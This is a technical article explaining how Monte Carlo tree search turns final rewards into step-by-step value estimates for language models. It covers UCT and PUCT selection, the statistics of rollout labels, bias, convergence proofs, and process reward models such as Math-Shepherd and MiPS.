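# Tree search that turns final outcomes into step-by-step value estimates for language models

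## From one final reward to a value for every step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates how good a decision is by sampling many possible continuations and averaging their outcomes. Programmers developed it for board games, above all Go. In the 2020s, researchers began applying it to large language models, neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They use it for tasks that take many steps, such as solving a mathematics problem line by line or finding a product in an online shop. These tasks often give a single reward at the end. Tree search uses that reward to estimate the value of each step, and developers can use the estimates to train the model or to guide it while it works.

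Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution to an algebra problem and gets the answer wrong. A checker compares the answer with the key and returns 0. Perhaps the first six steps are sound, the seventh drops a minus sign, and the last three are correct arithmetic on a wrong number. But the checker would also return 0 if the model had misread the question in step 1 or made two separate mistakes. The 0 is consistent with all 1,023 possible combinations of faulty steps. A reward of 1 would be only a little more informative, since a model can get a step wrong and still reach the right answer.

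The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a final result. Many training methods avoid it by comparing an attempt's final reward with the average over several attempts at the same task and giving every token in the attempt the difference. Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and judges this approach workable for fairly short reasoning but less informative as tasks get longer. Grade-school word problems take 3 to 10 steps and competition mathematics 20 to 100. An agent (a model that acts in an environment such as a browser or a code repository) may take more than 100 turns to fix software. If it fails because it called the wrong tool at turn 3, all its turns receive the same penalty, even if it did everything right afterwards.

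### Values and advantages

The vocabulary for a finer accounting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The *policy* is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. The *state* s, or prefix, is the task plus all steps so far, together with anything an agent has observed. A *step* a is one action: a line or segment of reasoning, or one agent move such as a search or a click. Where one step stops and the next begins is a design choice. Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, allow anything from a single token to a whole segment of text, and point out that finer steps make a search more detailed and more expensive. The *outcome reward* R is the single score at the end, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Three quantities follow:

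- the state value V(s) is the expected R when the policy carries on from s;
- the action value Q(s,a) is the expected R when step a comes next in s and the policy carries on from there;
- the advantage of a step is Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which it beats what the policy would do on average.

If the reward is 1 for a correct outcome and 0 otherwise, V(s) is the probability that the policy will finish correctly from s. This value depends on the policy as well as the text so far. If a weak model fails nine times in ten when it continues from a flawless half-finished proof, the value of that proof is 0.1 for that model.

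In general, Q has two parts, an immediate reward r and the average value of the states that might come next:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Written reasoning simplifies this. The next state s′ is the old text with the new step appended, so there is only one possible s′ and its probability is 1. Since r is also 0 until the solution ends, Q(s,a) = V(s′), which means the value of a step is the value of the state it leads to. For the last step, V(s′) is R. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, treat these fixed transitions as the standard assumption in tree search for reasoning. However, feeding the same text back into a model may not restore the exact internal state in which the model wrote it, and Zhang recommends measuring the noise this adds.

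The advantage of a reasoning step is then V(s′) − V(s), the change in the chance of success from before the step to after it. Suppose the model solves the problem in the ten-step example half the time, so V starts at 0.5. The first six steps are good and raise V to 0.6. The dropped minus sign in step 7 lowers it to 0.05, because the model rarely corrects such a slip, and the last three steps bring it to 0. Step 7 has an advantage of −0.55, which singles it out. Along any solution, the advantages sum to R minus the starting value, which here is 0.1 − 0.55 − 0.05 = −0.5.

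For agents, the shortcut often fails because the environment also affects what happens next. Suppose a click loads the right page four times in five, leaving the agent in a state worth 0.7, and otherwise times out, leaving it in a state worth 0.2. The click is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so scoring it at 0.2 after a single time-out would undervalue it because of bad luck. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that the reward observed after an agent's step also reflects its later actions and the length of the episode. Part of the environment, such as a server's session data, may also be hidden, so the environment can be in different states after identical histories. If each search or purchase has its own cost, r is no longer 0 and has to go back into the formula.

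Agents also raise a practical difficulty, because a search has to return to the same state to compare different steps from it. With text, this only requires keeping a copy of the prefix. On a live website, clicks and form submissions can have unpredictable effects that an agent cannot reliably undo, and resetting the site and replaying every action from the start is slow (*WebOperator*, 2025). Some actions, such as sending an email or executing a trade, cannot be undone at all (*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

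### The four phases of the search

Nobody can compute V exactly for a language model, since that would mean summing over every possible continuation, but sampling can estimate it. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the use of sampling in computer Go to a 1993 program by the physicist Bernd Brügmann. It played random moves to the end of the game many times and averaged the results for each candidate first move. In 2006 Rémi Coulom organised such samples into a growing tree and named the method Monte Carlo tree search. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, by Kocsis and Szepesvári, introduced UCT the same year, a rule for deciding which branch to sample next. Go programs improved from middling to strong amateur level within a few years. DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks that proposed moves and evaluated positions, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to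 one.

The tree's root is the task. Every other node is a state, and the link leading down to it is a step. For each step the program stores two numbers, N(s,a), the number of times the search has gone through it, and Q(s,a), the average result so far. One pass of the search is a *simulation* and has four phases. (Some authors use "simulation" for the third phase only; the names here are close to those in *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks.)

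*Selection* starts at the root and follows a scoring rule downwards, one step at a time, until it reaches a state whose next steps are not yet in the tree. *Expansion* adds some: the policy proposes one or more possible next steps, and each becomes a new node. *Evaluation* puts a number r on a new node. The classical way is a rollout, in which the policy writes on to the end and a checker scores the answer. The alternative is a value model, a trained network that predicts the expected final reward directly from the state. A rollout gives a noisy but honest sample of the policy's results, at the price of generating the rest of the solution. A value model needs only one quick computation and brings its own errors into the tree. *Backup* then carries r from the new node up to the root and updates every step on the path:

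N ← N + 1, then Q ← Q + (r − Q)/N

The second formula computes an ordinary average without storing past results. If a step has averaged 2/3 over three simulations and the fourth returns 1, the new value is 2/3 + (1 − 2/3)/4 = 0.75, the mean of three successes and one failure. The difference r − Q is the gap between the new result and the current average, and dividing by N makes each new result change the average less as simulations accumulate. Each rollout updates the estimates of all the steps above it. The main simpler alternative to tree search samples rollouts separately from each step and doesn't reuse them in this way.

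Some systems back up the best result found below a node instead of the average. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for code, where a test suite gives a reliable pass or fail, and the average for mathematics, where results are noisier. The maximum shows whether any good result was found below a step, while the average estimates how often good results occur there.

### Choosing which step to try

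Selection has to divide a limited number of simulations between steps that look good and steps about which little is known. UCT treats every state as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, one for each step, and picks the step with the highest score:

UCT score = Q(s,a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

Q(s,a) is higher for steps that have done well. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the step's visit count N(s,a) rises and grows slowly when the parent state's count N(s) rises but N(s,a) does not. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, the search eventually returns to every step. A step with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search tries it first. C sets how much the uncertainty matters, and *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024) keeps the usual default of √2.

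Hoeffding's inequality justifies that default. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an average of n samples falls short of the true mean by c or more is at most e^(−2nc²). With c equal to the UCT bonus, this bound becomes N(s)^(−4), so the score is an optimistic estimate that the true value very rarely exceeds. Inside a tree, the samples don't fully meet the inequality's assumptions, because the choices made further down keep changing. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that with suitable constants the search still converges on the best step as the number of simulations grows.

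PUCT, the kind of rule that AlphaGo and its successors use, also takes account of what the policy thinks of each step beforehand:

PUCT score = Q(s,a) + c_puct × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here P(s,a) is the policy's probability for the step, often rescaled so that the candidates in the tree sum to 1, and c_puct has the same role as C. The 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus finite for an unvisited step, so the search can leave an unlikely step untried for a long time. This saves simulations when the policy's probabilities are a good guide, but wastes them when the policy assigns the right step a low probability. Wei and colleagues list c_puct values between 1 and 4 and 16 to 128 rollouts per search as typical for mathematics.

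### An example with six simulations

Suppose a problem has two candidate first steps, A and B, and each simulation ends in a rollout that scores 1 or 0. Four simulations go through A and return 1, 1, 0 and 1. Two go through B and both return 0. With C = √2, UCT produces this four-to-two split if the outcomes arrive in the following order (the UCT scores shown are those before each choice).

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Step tried | Outcome | Q(A) | Q(B) | Root average |
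|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | A | 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | – | untried | B | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 1.18 | A | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.48 | A | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.63 | 1.67 | B | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.27 | A | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |

The fifth simulation is the interesting one. B had failed on its only try, but A had just failed too, and B's larger bonus was enough to earn it a second chance. After six simulations Q(A) = 0.75, Q(B) = 0 and the root average is 3/6 = 0.5. Measured against that average, A has an advantage of +0.25 and B of −0.5. The scores for the seventh choice are:

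A: 0.75 + √2 × √(ln 6 / 4) = 0.75 + 0.95 = 1.70

B: 0 + √2 × √(ln 6 / 2) = 0 + 1.34 = 1.34

The seventh simulation goes to A again. If A's average stayed at 0.75, B would get its third visit at the eleventh simulation. With C above about 2.7, the seventh simulation would go to B instead. PUCT with c_puct = 2 would also choose B if the policy had given A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.7, because the scores would be 1.04 for A and 1.14 for B.

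If the policy chose A and B equally often without search, its expected reward on these figures would be (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375. The root average is higher, at 0.5, because selection sent twice as many simulations through A, the better step. With more simulations, the root average moves further from the policy's own value and towards the value of the best step in the tree. This is an upward bias if the number is meant to estimate how well the model would do unaided, but it makes the number a better guide to what the model could do with search. Separate rollouts from each state are not skewed this way. B's two failures are weak evidence that it is a bad step, because a step from which the policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time will fail twice in a row about half the time.

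### What changes from Go to language

A Go program can list every legal move, around 200 in a typical position, but nobody can list every sentence that might come next in a proof. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, therefore had the policy sample a handful of candidates at each node, dropped the duplicates and then fixed the list. The search can't reach a good step outside that sample, however many simulations follow. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 to 50 lifted the share of puzzles solved by their AlphaZero-style search from 42 to 63 to 75 per cent. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, going from 6 candidates to 10 made no difference. Searching over single tokens would avoid the problem, since a model's vocabulary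 is finite, but it would make the tree far deeper.

The trees are shallow when each step is a whole sentence. Feng and colleagues capped theirs at 8 steps for GSM8K and 4 for the Game of 24, whereas a game of Go lasts about 250 moves. There is usually no opponent, so the backup doesn't have to alternate between one player's gain and the other's loss. A rollout finishes a short mathematics problem within a few hundred tokens, and a program can then check the answer against the key, which makes final outcomes a practical source of step values.

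Random Go moves take almost no compute, and Plaat gives 1,000 to 10,000 simulations as a typical search. Each token of a language model's rollout requires a pass through a large network, so typical budgets for mathematics stop at around a hundred simulations. The model's rollouts are also much better informed than random play, so each one provides more information about the state it started from. Since 2023, solutions have become longer, and rollouts now take more compute. Zhang puts competition problems at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens per attempt, and at that length a rollout from an early step takes nearly as much compute as a whole new solution.

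### Outcome reward models and process reward models

If the right answer is known, a simple program can assign the outcome reward. If it isn't, as is usual once a model is in use, developers can train an outcome reward model (ORM), which reads a finished solution and predicts whether it is right. An ORM still gives one number per solution, so the credit assignment problem remains.

A process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the network reads the problem and the steps so far, then outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number towards a label for the latest step. The labels may come from people who check solutions step by step, as in the PRM800K data set, or from an automatic procedure such as rollouts or tree search. Zhang regards PRMs as a form of credit assignment.

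The meaning of a PRM's score depends on those labels. Human annotators mark whether a step is correct, so a PRM trained on their labels predicts correctness. Rollouts measure how often the policy succeeds after the step. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average label, so a PRM trained this way on success rates approximates V(s′) and is effectively a value model. Besta and colleagues distinguish the two terms, using "value model" for a network that judges a whole line of reasoning from a given node and "reward model" for one that judges a single step.

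Rollouts are usually turned into either soft or hard labels. A step's soft label is the share of its rollouts that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the six-simulation example, step A gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1, and step B gets 0 for both. If only one of A's four rollouts had succeeded, its soft label would be 0.25 and its hard label would still be 1.

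## How the error of a step value shrinks with more simulations

Step A's soft label of 0.75 comes from four rollouts. Even if its true success rate is exactly 0.75, another four rollouts would give a different figure 58 per cent of the time. The estimate's reliability depends on how many rollouts it uses and how the search chose them. Independent rollouts are the simplest case, because every step gets a fixed number of samples that don't affect one another.

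Each rollout works like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up 1 with probability p, the step's true success rate. The share of successes in n tosses has a typical error, the standard error, of

standard error = √( p(1−p) / n )

The standard error of a step value is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. If a rollout from that step succeeds with probability p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for 8 rollouts and 0.09 for 32. The error is largest at p = 0.5 and falls as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 0.1, for example, 8 rollouts give a standard error of 0.11.

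Whether a standard error of 0.18 is small enough depends on the size of the difference that matters. In the ten-step algebra solution, the dropped minus sign cut the value from 0.6 to 0.05. With 8 rollouts before the step and 8 after it, the difference has a standard error of 0.19, so the fall of 0.55 is nearly three standard errors. Choosing between two decent steps is much harder. If their true rates are 0.6 and 0.5, the standard error of the difference is √((0.24 + 0.25)/n), or 0.7/√n, where n is the number of rollouts for each step. For the better step to get the higher estimate 95 per cent of the time, the gap of 0.1 must equal 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 130 rollouts for each step. With 8 each, the worse step gets the higher estimate a quarter of the time and the two tie another 18 per cent of the time.

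| Rollouts per step | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Step with p = 0.6 ranks above step with p = 0.5 (ties split) | Hard label is 0 although p = 0.1 | Hard label is 1 although p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 65% | 43% | 15% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 72% | 19% | 28% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 79% | 3% | 48% |
| 128 | 0.04 | 95% | under 0.1% | 92% |

The last two columns concern hard labels, whose errors behave differently. A step gets a 1 if any rollout from it succeeds, so a step with success rate p gets a 0 with probability (1−p)ⁿ after n rollouts. If p is 0.1, that happens 43 per cent of the time with 8 rollouts and 3 per cent with 32. But with enough rollouts, every step from which the model can succeed eventually gets a 1, including a faulty step that the model repairs only once in fifty tries. Adding rollouts therefore lowers the success rate a step needs to get a 1, as well as making the label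 more precise. For an even chance of a 1, a step needs a success rate of about 8 per cent with 8 rollouts and about 2 per cent with 32.

A hard label is also the same whether one or twelve of 16 simulations succeed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the number of successes as binomial, as above, and derives that positive labels become less noisy as the share of successful simulations rises.

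*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used each of four models to generate 8 rollouts per step, and checked the resulting hard labels against ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. Labels that put the error too early came mostly from problems the model seldom solved, as (1−p)ⁿ would predict, since all eight rollouts from a sound step can easily fail when p is low throughout. Other labels put the error too late because the model had repaired the mistake during a rollout, and more rollouts would not help there. Compute also limits precision. Ding and colleagues count 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution at 8 per step, and the same solution would need 1,300 at 130 per step.

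### How a tree divides its simulations

The number of visits per step falls quickly with depth. If 40 simulations spread evenly over five first steps, each step gets 8 visits, and if each of those steps has five children, each child gets 1.6 on average. With a success probability of 0.5, the standard errors are roughly 0.08 at the root, 0.18 one level down and 0.40 at the level below that, where the error is so large that the estimates are almost useless.

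Each rollout contributes to the value estimate of every node it passes through. Suppose 200 simulations are spread evenly over the 25 second-level nodes. Each of those nodes then has 8 rollouts, each first step has 40, and the root has 200. Sampling each node separately would take 200 rollouts at each of the three levels, or 600 in total, to match these counts, so the tree needs a third as many. The true reduction is somewhat smaller, because rollouts that share early steps tend to succeed or fail together.

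Real searches don't spread simulations evenly across steps. Suppose two steps succeed 60 and 10 per cent of the time. If their averages stayed at these true values, UCT with C = √2 would split 100 simulations roughly 86 to 14. With success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, the split would be a fairly even 61 to 39, leaving both steps well short of 130 rollouts. So at the simulation budgets practical for language models, selection mostly saves effort on clearly bad steps. Those steps also end up with the noisiest value estimates, which is a drawback if the tree is meant to supply training labels for bad steps as well as good ones.

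### Three different targets

Selection also changes what the numbers in the tree estimate. V(s), the model's usual chance of success from s, is the *policy value*, and independent rollouts estimate it without bias. A search for the best solution has a different target, the *best reachable value*, which is what the model could achieve by always choosing the best step among the candidates in the tree. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) gives the standard definition, which works upwards from the leaves, starting with whatever value the leaf evaluation assigns and taking the highest action value at each node above. What an ordinary tree stores is neither of these but a *visit-weighted average*:

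stored value of s = Σ (N(s,a)/N(s)) × Q(s,a)

Suppose the policy picks the steps with success rates of 0.6 and 0.1 equally often. The policy value is then 0.35, and the best reachable value is 0.6. Under the same simplification as before, the stored average would be about 0.48 after 20 simulations, 0.53 after 100 and 0.58 after 1,000. This average depends on the number of simulations and on C as well as on the state, so labels from searches with different settings are not directly comparable. A developer who wants the policy value can remove most of the skew by recalculating each node's value with the policy's probabilities as weights instead of the visit shares.

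UCT and plain Monte Carlo sampling can converge on different steps as the best one. Kocsis and Szepesvári compared the two on artificial two-player game trees, with plain sampling picking moves uniformly at random. UCT's rate of wrong moves went to zero as simulations increased, while plain sampling's levelled off at a substantial rate. More samples only made plain sampling's estimates of each move's value under random play more precise, and the move with the highest value under random play is sometimes not the best move.

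The stored average underestimates the best reachable value, and the maximum of noisy averages overestimates it. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019), which credits both observations to Coulom's 2006 work, proposes a compromise called the power mean. To compute it, each Q is raised to a power k, and the k-th root is taken of the visit-weighted average. With k = 1 the result is the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the maximum. In the two-step example, k = 2 would turn the average of 0.53 after 100 simulations into 0.56, and k = 4 would turn it into 0.58. According to *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), programs usually back up the average when simulations are few and favour the maximum when they are many.

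### What the convergence proofs guarantee

The 2006 theorem of Kocsis and Szepesvári assumes a fixed number of steps to choose from in each state, a limited depth, rewards between 0 and 1 and a single best step. According to the theorem, if the bonuses are suitably scaled, the expected average at the root approaches the best reachable value at a rate of (log n)/n, where n is the number of simulations, and the chance of recommending the wrong step falls as a power of n. The proof starts at the lowest choice in the tree, where the rewards are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies, and works upwards. Higher up, the rewards drift as the choices below change, and the proof is meant to show that the averages still settle quickly enough for the same argument to apply again.

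Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in this upward step. One of its lemmas needs a kind of independence that fails inside a tree, where each choice depends on earlier results. The argument also needs large deviations in the search's total reward to become exponentially rare. Earlier work on the slot-machine problem had shown that they become rare only as a power of n, even when the payouts don't drift. A bonus that grows with the logarithm of the visits is too small to allow for such deviations. Shah and colleagues replaced it with one proportional to N(s)^(1/4) / N(s,a)^(1/2) and proved that, at the best setting,

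| expected root value − V*(s) | ≤ γ^H ε₀ + O(1/√n)

Here V* is the value under the best possible choices, γ is a discount below 1 that shrinks later rewards, H is the depth of the tree and ε₀ is the largest error in the leaf values. PUCT's bonus also grows as a power of the visit count, a resemblance the authors note. Later analyses such as *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) build on the corrected proof.

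The term γ^H ε₀ does not depend on n, so more simulations at the same depth can't reduce it. Only a deeper tree or better leaf values would. Even with γ = 0.95, a tree 8 levels deep keeps 66 per cent of the leaf error. Step values in this field usually have no discount, which puts them outside the theorem and would leave the leaf error at full size. The error is also measured against V*, so a rollout from the ordinary policy counts as a biased leaf value even though it is an unbiased sample of the policy value.

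The other term shrinks at the same rate as the error of independent rollouts, O(1/√n), but this notation omits a large constant. For a single node with K candidates, rewards between −1 and 1, and a gap Δ between the best and second-best candidates, the bound includes a term of at least 2(K−1)(2/Δ)²/√n. With five candidates and a gap of 0.1, this is 3,200/√n, which drops below 1 only after about ten million simulations. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the bound provides no useful guarantee for a search with 100 simulations.

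Some of the assumptions hold for language models. Rewards of 0 and 1 are bounded, and written reasoning has fixed transitions. The set of steps is finite only because the search works from a short list of candidates. The assumption of a single best step often fails, since two wordings of the same step have the same value. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal steps does little harm, but the bound becomes useless as the gap Δ approaches 0.

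The assumption that an action always leads to the same next state also fails for agents. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends the result of Shah and colleagues to actions with random outcomes, provided the probabilities stay the same. This covers a click that loads the right page four times in five, but not a shop whose stock changes during the search, because the paper names changing probabilities as a limit of its proof.

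Even where the assumptions hold, convergence can be extremely slow. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) studies a chain of D decisions in which the search can either leave or continue. The reward is 1 − 1/D for leaving at the first decision, slightly less for each later exit, and 1 only for continuing to the end, so results get worse along the best path until its last step. With D = 25 and a bonus of the form used by Shah and colleagues, the search needs at least 2^1024 simulations to reach the end for the first time, whereas checking every path takes about 2^25, or 34 million. The original UCT and the AlphaZero rule do similarly badly. The chain is an artificial worst case, and a search that never revisits a finished path would avoid the problem. But a proof in which the only good approach looks unpromising until the last line would be difficult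 in the same way.

A more common problem in language-model searches is that most nodes get too few visits to guide selection. Kocsis and Szepesvári point out that when a search rarely returns to the same states, it degenerates into plain Monte Carlo sampling. With five candidates per node and 100 simulations, this happens by about the third level, where there are more nodes than simulations.

### Bias from choosing and stopping

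An average can be biased as well as noisy if the results affect which samples the search takes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three sources of this bias, some of which can raise the average while others lower it.

The highest of several noisy estimates is biased upwards. Suppose five steps all have a true success rate of 0.5 and each gets 8 rollouts. The highest estimate will average 0.70, because it usually comes from a step whose rollouts were lucky. With 20 such steps, the average rises to 0.82. Giving each of the five steps 32 rollouts instead of 8 lowers it from 0.70 to about 0.60. A backup that takes the maximum carries this excess up the tree and can add to it at every level where it takes another maximum. A fresh set of rollouts from the chosen step gives an unbiased estimate, but requires more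 computation.

Sampling good-looking steps more often has the opposite effect on each step's own average, making it too low in expectation. Imagine a step with a true success rate of 0.5 that gets one rollout, and a second only if the first succeeds. Half the time the first rollout fails and the average stays at 0. Otherwise the average is 1 or 0.5, with equal probability. The expected average is therefore 0.375. UCT creates a similar bias. If a step's early rollouts are unlucky, the search samples other steps and leaves the low average uncorrected, but if they are lucky, it samples the step more, which pulls the average back towards the true rate. Shin and colleagues show that the bias is exactly minus the covariance between a step's average and its number of samples, divided by the expected number of samples.

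Stopping at the first success also biases an average upwards. It is a natural economy with hard labels, since one success settles the label. A step with p = 0.5 then needs about 2 rollouts instead of 8. But if a developer later reuses the counts as soft labels, the expected share of successes is no longer p. Without a cap on the number of rollouts, it is

p × ln(1/p) / (1−p)

This gives 0.69 for a true rate of 0.5 and 0.26 for a true rate of 0.1. The values of weak steps rise most in proportion, so the labels make those steps look closer to good ones than they are.

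### Adaptive allocation and learned reliability

Because p(1−p) is largest at 0.5, a fixed number of rollouts per step gives very uneven precision. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes AMCS, a system that adjusts the number as results come in. It starts with 6 rollouts from a step and sorts them into three clusters by their length and the probability the model assigned to their words. It then estimates the uncertainty of each cluster's success rate with the Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works with small samples. It runs more rollouts until the estimated uncertainty falls to 0.1 or the total reaches 32. The final value weights the clusters by size, so it equals the overall share of successes, and the clusters affect only how many rollouts are run.

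AMCS used 20 rollouts on average for steps with values between 0.4 and 0.6 and about 7 for those below 0.2 or above 0.8, compared with a fixed 16 for every step. By the standard-error formula, the AMCS counts give an error of about 0.11 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, whereas 16 rollouts give 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.075 at p = 0.1. AMCS therefore makes the precision more even and saves rollouts on steps with low or high values, but it improves the estimates near 0.5 only slightly.

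Ma and colleagues trained a PRM on about 200,000 solutions labelled this way and used it to pick the best of four answers from other models. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 23.4 per cent, against 20.9 with a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. With GLM-4-9B, the difference was smaller, at 31.7 against 30.9. The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH500, and MATH500 is also one of the four benchmarks. On the other three, GLM-4-9B scored 11.7, 19.3 and 17.8 with the AMCS PRM and 11.7, 18.2 and 17.6 with the PRM800K one. The two PRMs were also trained on different solutions, so even these small gains can't be attributed to the allocation of rollouts alone.

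*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the number of rollouts fixed at 16 and changes what the PRM learns from them. Its model, BetaPRM, outputs a success probability μ and a second number κ, which is higher when the estimate of μ is more certain. Together these describe a Beta distribution over the possible success rates, with a standard deviation of √(μ(1−μ)/(κ+1)). Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the observed count of successes. If μ is 0.5 and κ is 2, all 17 counts from 0 to 16 are equally likely, at about 6 per cent each. If κ is very large, 8 successes have a probability of 20 per cent and 16 successes almost none, so a high κ improves the training score only when μ is close to the true success rate. Training also adds a penalty when κ is high and μ is far from the observed share of successes.

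When every step has the same number of rollouts, the usual cross-entropy loss on the ratio of successes already equals the binomial log-likelihood of the count, apart from a constant factor and a term that the model can't affect. BetaPRM adds κ, but it overstates the contrast when it presents its approach as an improvement on training with the ratio, which it says forces the model to fit noise.

The added number seems useful. In experiments on problems with images, each PRM tried to pick the best of 16 solutions from the same pool. BetaPRM gave lower scores to solutions with many uncertain steps and beat a standard PRM by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. The two were about equal at finding individual faulty steps, with differences between −0.6 and +1.2 points. This is not surprising, because knowing how reliable a success rate is does not show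 whether the step is correct.

Li and colleagues also used κ to decide when to stop generating. Their procedure samples solutions in batches and stops once the leading solution's pessimistic score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it returns to an uncertain step in a promising solution and samples new continuations from there. This used 17 to 34 per cent fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions and slightly raised accuracy on all four benchmarks. To test whether κ was needed, they ran the same procedure with a standard PRM and √(μ(1−μ)) as the measure of uncertainty. On the MathVision benchmark, with InternVL2.5-8B as the underlying model, accuracy fell from 26.0 to 22.4 per cent and token use rose by 27 per cent.

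## Math-Shepherd and VinePPO: independent rollouts from each step

Tree search is only worth using if it improves on independent rollouts, which are much simpler to run. Math-Shepherd turns the step values from these rollouts into labels for training a process reward model (PRM), which can then score new solutions without any rollouts. VinePPO uses the values directly to train the policy.

### Math-Shepherd

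In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2024) aimed to train a PRM without paying people to check steps. One model writes solutions to problems with known answers, and a *completer* model then writes N rollouts from the end of each step. A program compares each rollout's answer with the known answer, and the results are used to give each step a soft or hard label. The completer can be a different model from the one that wrote the solution, and the labels then measure the completer's chance of success from that point.

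For the main data set, the completer was LLemma-7B, a model trained on mathematical text, which ran eight rollouts from each step. These rollouts provided step labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. *Math-Shepherd* reports that hard labels from four rollouts matched human judgement on 86 per cent of the steps in a sample checked by hand.

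Math-Shepherd trained the PRM on the hard labels. It ranked finished solutions by their lowest step score, since a single error can ruin an answer.

In one test, a fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B generated 256 solutions per problem, and the PRM selected one. The selected solution was right on 44.5 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 40.4 per cent for an ORM and 39.4 per cent for a majority vote over the answers. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, the PRM's lead over the ORM was only 1.4 points.

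Math-Shepherd also used the PRM to give a reward after every step in reinforcement learning. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. The same training with a single reward from an ORM at the end reached 81.8 and 31.3 per cent, which is about three fifths of the improvement without any step scores.

### MiPS and the choice between soft and hard labels

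In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues independently developed almost the same method, which they called Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS). They trained their PRMs on soft labels and tested the method with Google's PaLM 2 models on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a set of entry-level Python tasks in which they treated each line of code as a step.

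A soft label is an unbiased estimate of the model's chance of success, but it is too low as a measure of whether the step is correct. If a model fails half the time from a perfectly sound step, the label is about 0.5. Hard labels err in the other direction when the model repairs a faulty step. Zihan Wang and colleagues reasoned that the best way to combine step scores should therefore depend on the type of label, and tested this on GSM8K with three 7-billion-parameter models (accuracy in per cent):

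| Labels | Solution's score | Llemma | Llemma tuned on MetaMath | Mistral tuned on MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | highest step score | 54.7 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Soft | lowest step score | 51.2 | 70.1 | 77.8 |
| Hard | highest step score | 50.2 | 68.9 | 78.1 |
| Hard | lowest step score | 52.4 | 70.8 | 79.2 |

Using soft labels and judging each solution by its highest step score beat Math-Shepherd's combination of hard labels and the lowest step score by 1.1 to 2.3 points. The PRM tended to give early steps lower scores than late ones, so the highest score usually came from near the end, when most mistakes would already be visible. This made it less likely that a solution would be judged by a good opening that preceded a fatal mistake.

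The early scores were also less reliable. On MBPP, a PRM that combined the scores of all the steps chose a correct program 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for an ORM. When it combined only the scores of the last three steps, it reached 57.8 per cent. On MATH, the PRM beat the ORM by about four points but lost to a majority vote, perhaps because the team had to use a smaller model for the PRM than for generating the solutions.

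### Counting the cost

A solution with M steps and k rollouts from each needs M × k rollouts, although in principle the last step needs none because its answer can be checked directly. For each of its 5,000 GSM8K training problems, MiPS generated 32 solutions averaging 4.5 steps, with 32 rollouts per step. That is about 4,600 rollouts per problem, or 23 million in total. MATH solutions averaged 11 steps, and MiPS used only 8 solutions per problem and 8 rollouts per step, for about 700 rollouts per problem.

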